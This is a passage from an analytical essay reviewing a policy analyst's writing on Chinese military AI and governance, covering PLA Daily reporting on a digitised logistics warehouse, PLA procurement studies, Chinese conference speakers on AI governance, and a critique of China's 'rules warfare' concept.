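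Her most detailed proposal for India is in the Takshashila Institution's *Tech By Theater* (2025), which her staff page lists as a blog post. India is preparing to group its forces into regional theatre commands, as China has done. Saxena suggests giving each command a "tech fusion pod" to handle cyber and information defence in its region. The pods would bring together military planners, researchers, ethical hackers, commercial drone-swarm operators, and AI-enabled "staff" for practising dogfights and simulating decisions. She would also have the Chief of Defence Staff, India's top military officer, act as the main cyber commander, and would abolish the existing national agencies, which she identifies only as "DCA and DSA".

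It isn't clear why the plan gives a regional command responsibility for dealing with a cyberattack on a power grid in Ladakh, since such an attack can come from anywhere. The second agency is presumably the Defence Space Agency, and she doesn't explain who would take over its work. In 2024 she had warned that civilian drone operators would be hard to train and supervise in war, but here she proposes using them, provided that India reforms security clearances and the military monitors them.

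### What the PLA Daily's wording suggests

Much of Saxena's evidence comes from the PLA's own newspaper, the PLA Daily. One example of how she uses it is a short post that the Takshashila Institution published in March 2026, almost certainly the one her staff page lists as "A 'New Era' of Smart Logistics". It concerns a brigade of the 82nd Group Army, in the Central Theatre Command, that had digitised its equipment warehouse. In the newspaper's account of an exercise, a sergeant types in a request, the location of a spare part appears on his screen, and a repair team loads the part and drives off.

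According to the post, each item has a radio tag with its own electronic code, and the system automatically records when the item enters or leaves. Soldiers can look up repairs in a manual that the brigade compiled with the manufacturers. The post links this collaboration to military-civil fusion. The system also monitors storage conditions and warns when stocks run low. These functions are all informatisation, and civilian warehouses have done similar things for years.

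But the PLA Daily compared the system to a "smart steward", using a Chinese word for "smart" that also appears in the term for intelligentisation. The post notes that the newspaper only called the system "like" a steward, because no AI was running the warehouse, and that the phrase probably shows the PLA wants AI to predict shortages and help make logistics decisions. That reading is sensible, though it relies on the newspaper's claim that the exercise went smoothly. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) adds that such systems need an uninterrupted flow of data, which an enemy could jam or corrupt.

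An earlier Takshashila Institution post, *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (January 2026), makes a similar distinction between experiments and "inflated expectations". A colleague may have written it, since it names no author and is missing from the posts on Saxena's staff page, which go back to July 2025. It describes PLA writers treating AI as a shortcut that could make up for a lack of combat experience, and researchers building military language models on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI system. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites procurement documents that support the point about DeepSeek.

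Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) also use procurement records in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a much larger study from Georgetown. They examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, looking for AI related to command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. These requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than newspaper features, because the PLA writes them to obtain something. They also cover the whole force, while Saxena's sources usually cover one brigade or one aircraft at a time.

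Neither source shows how well anything works. A long list of requests is consistent with her view in August 2026 that intelligentisation was going slowly, because an army asks for what it doesn't yet have. Her warehouse post also shows how the PLA describes ordinary software to its own soldiers after buying it, which procurement records probably wouldn't.

### Rules for AI

Saxena's writing on AI governance since the Scharre review is mostly about China's proposals. In *Ruminations & Ragers*, an issue of Eye on China, she reported on the September 2025 Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Chen Zhimin of Fudan University spoke there and distinguished risks inside AI models, such as biased data and decisions nobody can explain, from risks of misuse, such as crimes using deepfakes. He complained that a few rich countries and companies monopolised the core technology. Song Haitao,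 who directs an AI institute in Shanghai, called for global governance of military AI and in the same remarks praised AI's ability to give "precise, all-domain situational awareness".

She mostly did not challenge the speakers' claims, though she called Chen's tone pessimistic. The issue also mentions a Chinese initiative to spread open-source AI, with low-cost models such as DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Open models don't fit neatly into the two camps she described in 2023, since people in a democracy can download them too. In these writings, she does not give her own view on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on humans losing control of AI.

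Saxena was more critical in *It's The Rules, Stupid*, another issue of the newsletter, published in July 2026. In it, she analysed a PLA Daily article on "rules warfare" by a pseudonymous writer or group. The article's main idea is that a country can defeat a rival without fighting by controlling the rules the rival has to live under. For example, if the country's technical standards are adopted worldwide, the rival's products lose their markets.

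Saxena connects this with steps China is already taking, including its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, its calls for a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, and its proposals for outer space. In her reading, China's commentators accuse the West of exploiting the current rules and want China to write the next ones. Their patience reminds her of Mao's writing on protracted war. She doesn't discuss what the weapons treaty would prohibit, so it's unclear from her account whether it would restrain the PLA's own drones.

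She has three objections to the article:

- If every standards body is a battlefield, the word "war" no longer distinguishes anything, and every subject becomes a security matter.
- China can't champion an order centred on the United Nations, and pay a growing share of its costs, while dismissing its institutions as tools of hegemony.
- Announcing in the army's newspaper that rules are weapons gives China's rivals a perfect reason to tell other countries not to trust its proposals.

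The third is the most useful to an Indian diplomat, though she cautions that the PLA Daily is written for domestic readers and that its "Military Forum" pages publish ideas that may never become doctrine. She still suspects that Beijing agrees with the article, because China has been building up laws against foreign sanctions since 2021. Those laws show that it is ready to retaliate when others use rules against it, but they are poor evidence of why it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.
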